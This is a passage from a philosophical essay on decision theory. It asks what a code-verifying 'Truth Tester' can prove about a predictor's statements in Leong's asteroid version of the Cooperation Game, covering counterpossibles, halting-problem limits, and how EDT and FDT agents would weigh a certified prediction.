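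Here the statement stays the same while the physical situation changes, which is the reverse of Leong's Cooperation Game. A player who hears this statement would clearly benefit from looking at the other program's code, and if she looked, she would probably say that she had discovered whether its move depended on hers. But if dependence were only a matter of what the agent knows, as *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* suggests, she would have nothing more to find out about it after hearing the statement.

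If the certificate is about what would follow from a different output of the agent's decision function, the checker is vouching for a counterpossible, a conditional whose supposition is impossible. Some counterpossibles are substantive. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives two examples from the theory of computation, about problems that no algorithm can solve. Both suppose that an algorithm could decide the validity problem. It is true that the halting problem would then be decidable too, but false that arithmetical truth would be.

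Jenny's examples concern relative computability, or what a machine could compute if it had the answers to some other problem. A checker could similarly treat the agent's function as a component that the predictor calls. It could then prove what the predictor's code does when the component returns "left" and when it returns "right", without supposing that any mathematical function differs from itself. This would establish how the predictor's statements depend on the agent's answer. The method wouldn't extend to the asteroid, which doesn't call any component.

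Leong's agent has read the Truth Tester's code, so she ought to know which test it applies, an advantage the story doesn't mention. If it checks only that the statements are true, she knows she has the first certificate. If it tries the predictor on many different agents, she has the third. The code for that test would have to refer to agents who behave differently from her, which Leong wanted to hide.

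### What reading the code can prove

The agent reacts to the predictor, and the predictor has to allow for her reaction. A checker verifying the predictor must therefore reason about a program that models someone who has received its output. This circularity doesn't by itself make verification impossible. Another commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A computer built inside such a grid can store a complete, compressed description of the grid, including the computer itself.

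However, having a correct forecast is easier than announcing one. If a person always does the opposite of what people tell her she will do, neither "you will turn left" nor "you will turn right" can be a correct announcement, even if the predictor knows exactly how she will respond to each. A checker would therefore be wrong to certify that a predictor can always announce her choice correctly, no matter how good the code was.

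Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No predictor can therefore forecast every possible agent, since some of them may deliberate forever. A cautious predictor would simulate the agent for a fixed time and make no prediction if she hadn't decided by then. A checker might well prove that such a predictor makes only predictions that a completed simulation has confirmed. It would be much harder to prove that the predictor will ever make one.

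The checker has a similar limit, because no general procedure can decide, for every possible predictor, whether its statements are always true. But a checker can approve only the predictors for which it finds a proof and reject the rest, including some whose statements are always true. A certificate from such a checker is therefore strong evidence that a predictor's statements are always true, though the lack of one is very little evidence that any are false.

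Leong hid the predictor's workings from the agent to strengthen his example against Demski, but hiding them also makes it easier to believe that the predictor can forecast her. If she had its code, she could run it on herself, find out what it forecast, and do the opposite. A predictor that tried to simulate her would then have to simulate her simulating it, and so on until it ran out of time.

The certificate itself may change what she does. Suppose she turns right on hearing S from an unknown predictor, but left on hearing it from a certified one. If the predictor simulates her hearing S along with the Truth Tester's approval, its forecast will be correct only if the Truth Tester does approve it. A Truth Tester that checks whether the predictor is accurate before certification will find mistakes and reject it. One that checks whether the predictor will be accurate *once certified* will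 approve it, so two Truth Testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same code without either making an error.

Another limit, unrelated to self-reference, is that a proof about code covers only what the program does with its inputs. From the code, the Truth Tester can show that if the telescope data are correct and the model of the agent is faithful, then S is true. It can't show that anyone pointed the telescope at the right object, or that the agent won't turn her head the other way because a wasp has come in through the window. For these things the checker needs observations and a record of past predictions, so part of its assurance rests on the same sort of evidence that an agent with no checker would have used.

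### Whether the assurance is enough

The best case for acting on the assurance starts from the agent's excellent reason to believe S. Unless a hit is so improbable that turning right would make her doubt the chain, she should expect to lose the warehouse if she turns right and keep it if she turns left. As with the termite letter, everyone who heard S from an honest predictor and turned right lost her warehouse, and everyone who turned left kept it. Asking for more than this can seem like asking for a metaphysical extra that makes no difference to how much money anyone has.

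This is enough for an EDT agent. It is the argument for one-boxing, with an asteroid in place of the box, and she does not need a further belief about what the orbit depends on.

An FDT agent needs that further belief, and the best argument for attributing it to her relies on the checker's motives. A helpful checker knows why she wants the predictor inspected. If it had found that the predictor was only choosing between two equations, it would have warned her that S is useless for deciding which way to turn. It gave no warning, so by the ordinary standards of honest conversation, she may take its silence as a sign that the link is one she can use. She only needs to give that possibility a probability slightly above one in a thousand.

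This argument is somewhat convincing if the checker is a human who understands her situation. It is much less convincing if the checker is the Truth Tester, which verifies accuracy and does not give advice. Leong also introduced the Truth Tester to keep her from learning about the predictor's other options, and if she knows that, its silence is not evidence.

The case against is that the predictor can easily produce a true statement. Either S or S′ is bound to be true for any agent who ignores what the predictor says. If she was equally likely to turn either way, she had a 50% chance of hearing S without any link. If someone had arranged the orbit so that S would be true whatever she did, she would have been certain to hear it. Hearing S therefore at most doubles the odds she gives to such an arrangement. If she thought beforehand that there was one chance in a billion that someone was steering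 this asteroid according to a simulation of her neck, she should now put it at about two in a billion. S is more surprising to an agent who was 99% sure of turning right, but it still raises her odds only about fiftyfold. The original announcement is even weaker evidence, because a predictor free to pick any asteroid and any equation could be sure of finding a match.

In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent's threshold is also about one in a thousand, but her credence can easily exceed it. The predictor filled the box because of a forecast about her, and modelling her reasoning is one natural way to make such a forecast. In the asteroid case, nobody has done anything to the asteroid, so her credence that its orbit depends on her starts out tiny, and the checker's word that S is true hardly changes it.

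The case against is stronger on the question of dependence, because it doesn't require her to distrust the checker or the predictor, and it explains why S is true without appealing to the asteroid. But an EDT agent who is content to act on a match can accept every step of the argument and still turn left.

The checker could give an FDT agent what she lacks by running one more test. It would replace the agent's program with one that turns right whatever it hears, keep the asteroid data the same, and run the predictor again. If the predictor switched to S′ or kept quiet, it had been choosing its statements to match the facts. If it still said S with the asteroid on course to miss, it would be lying, unless its code was also about to move the asteroid.
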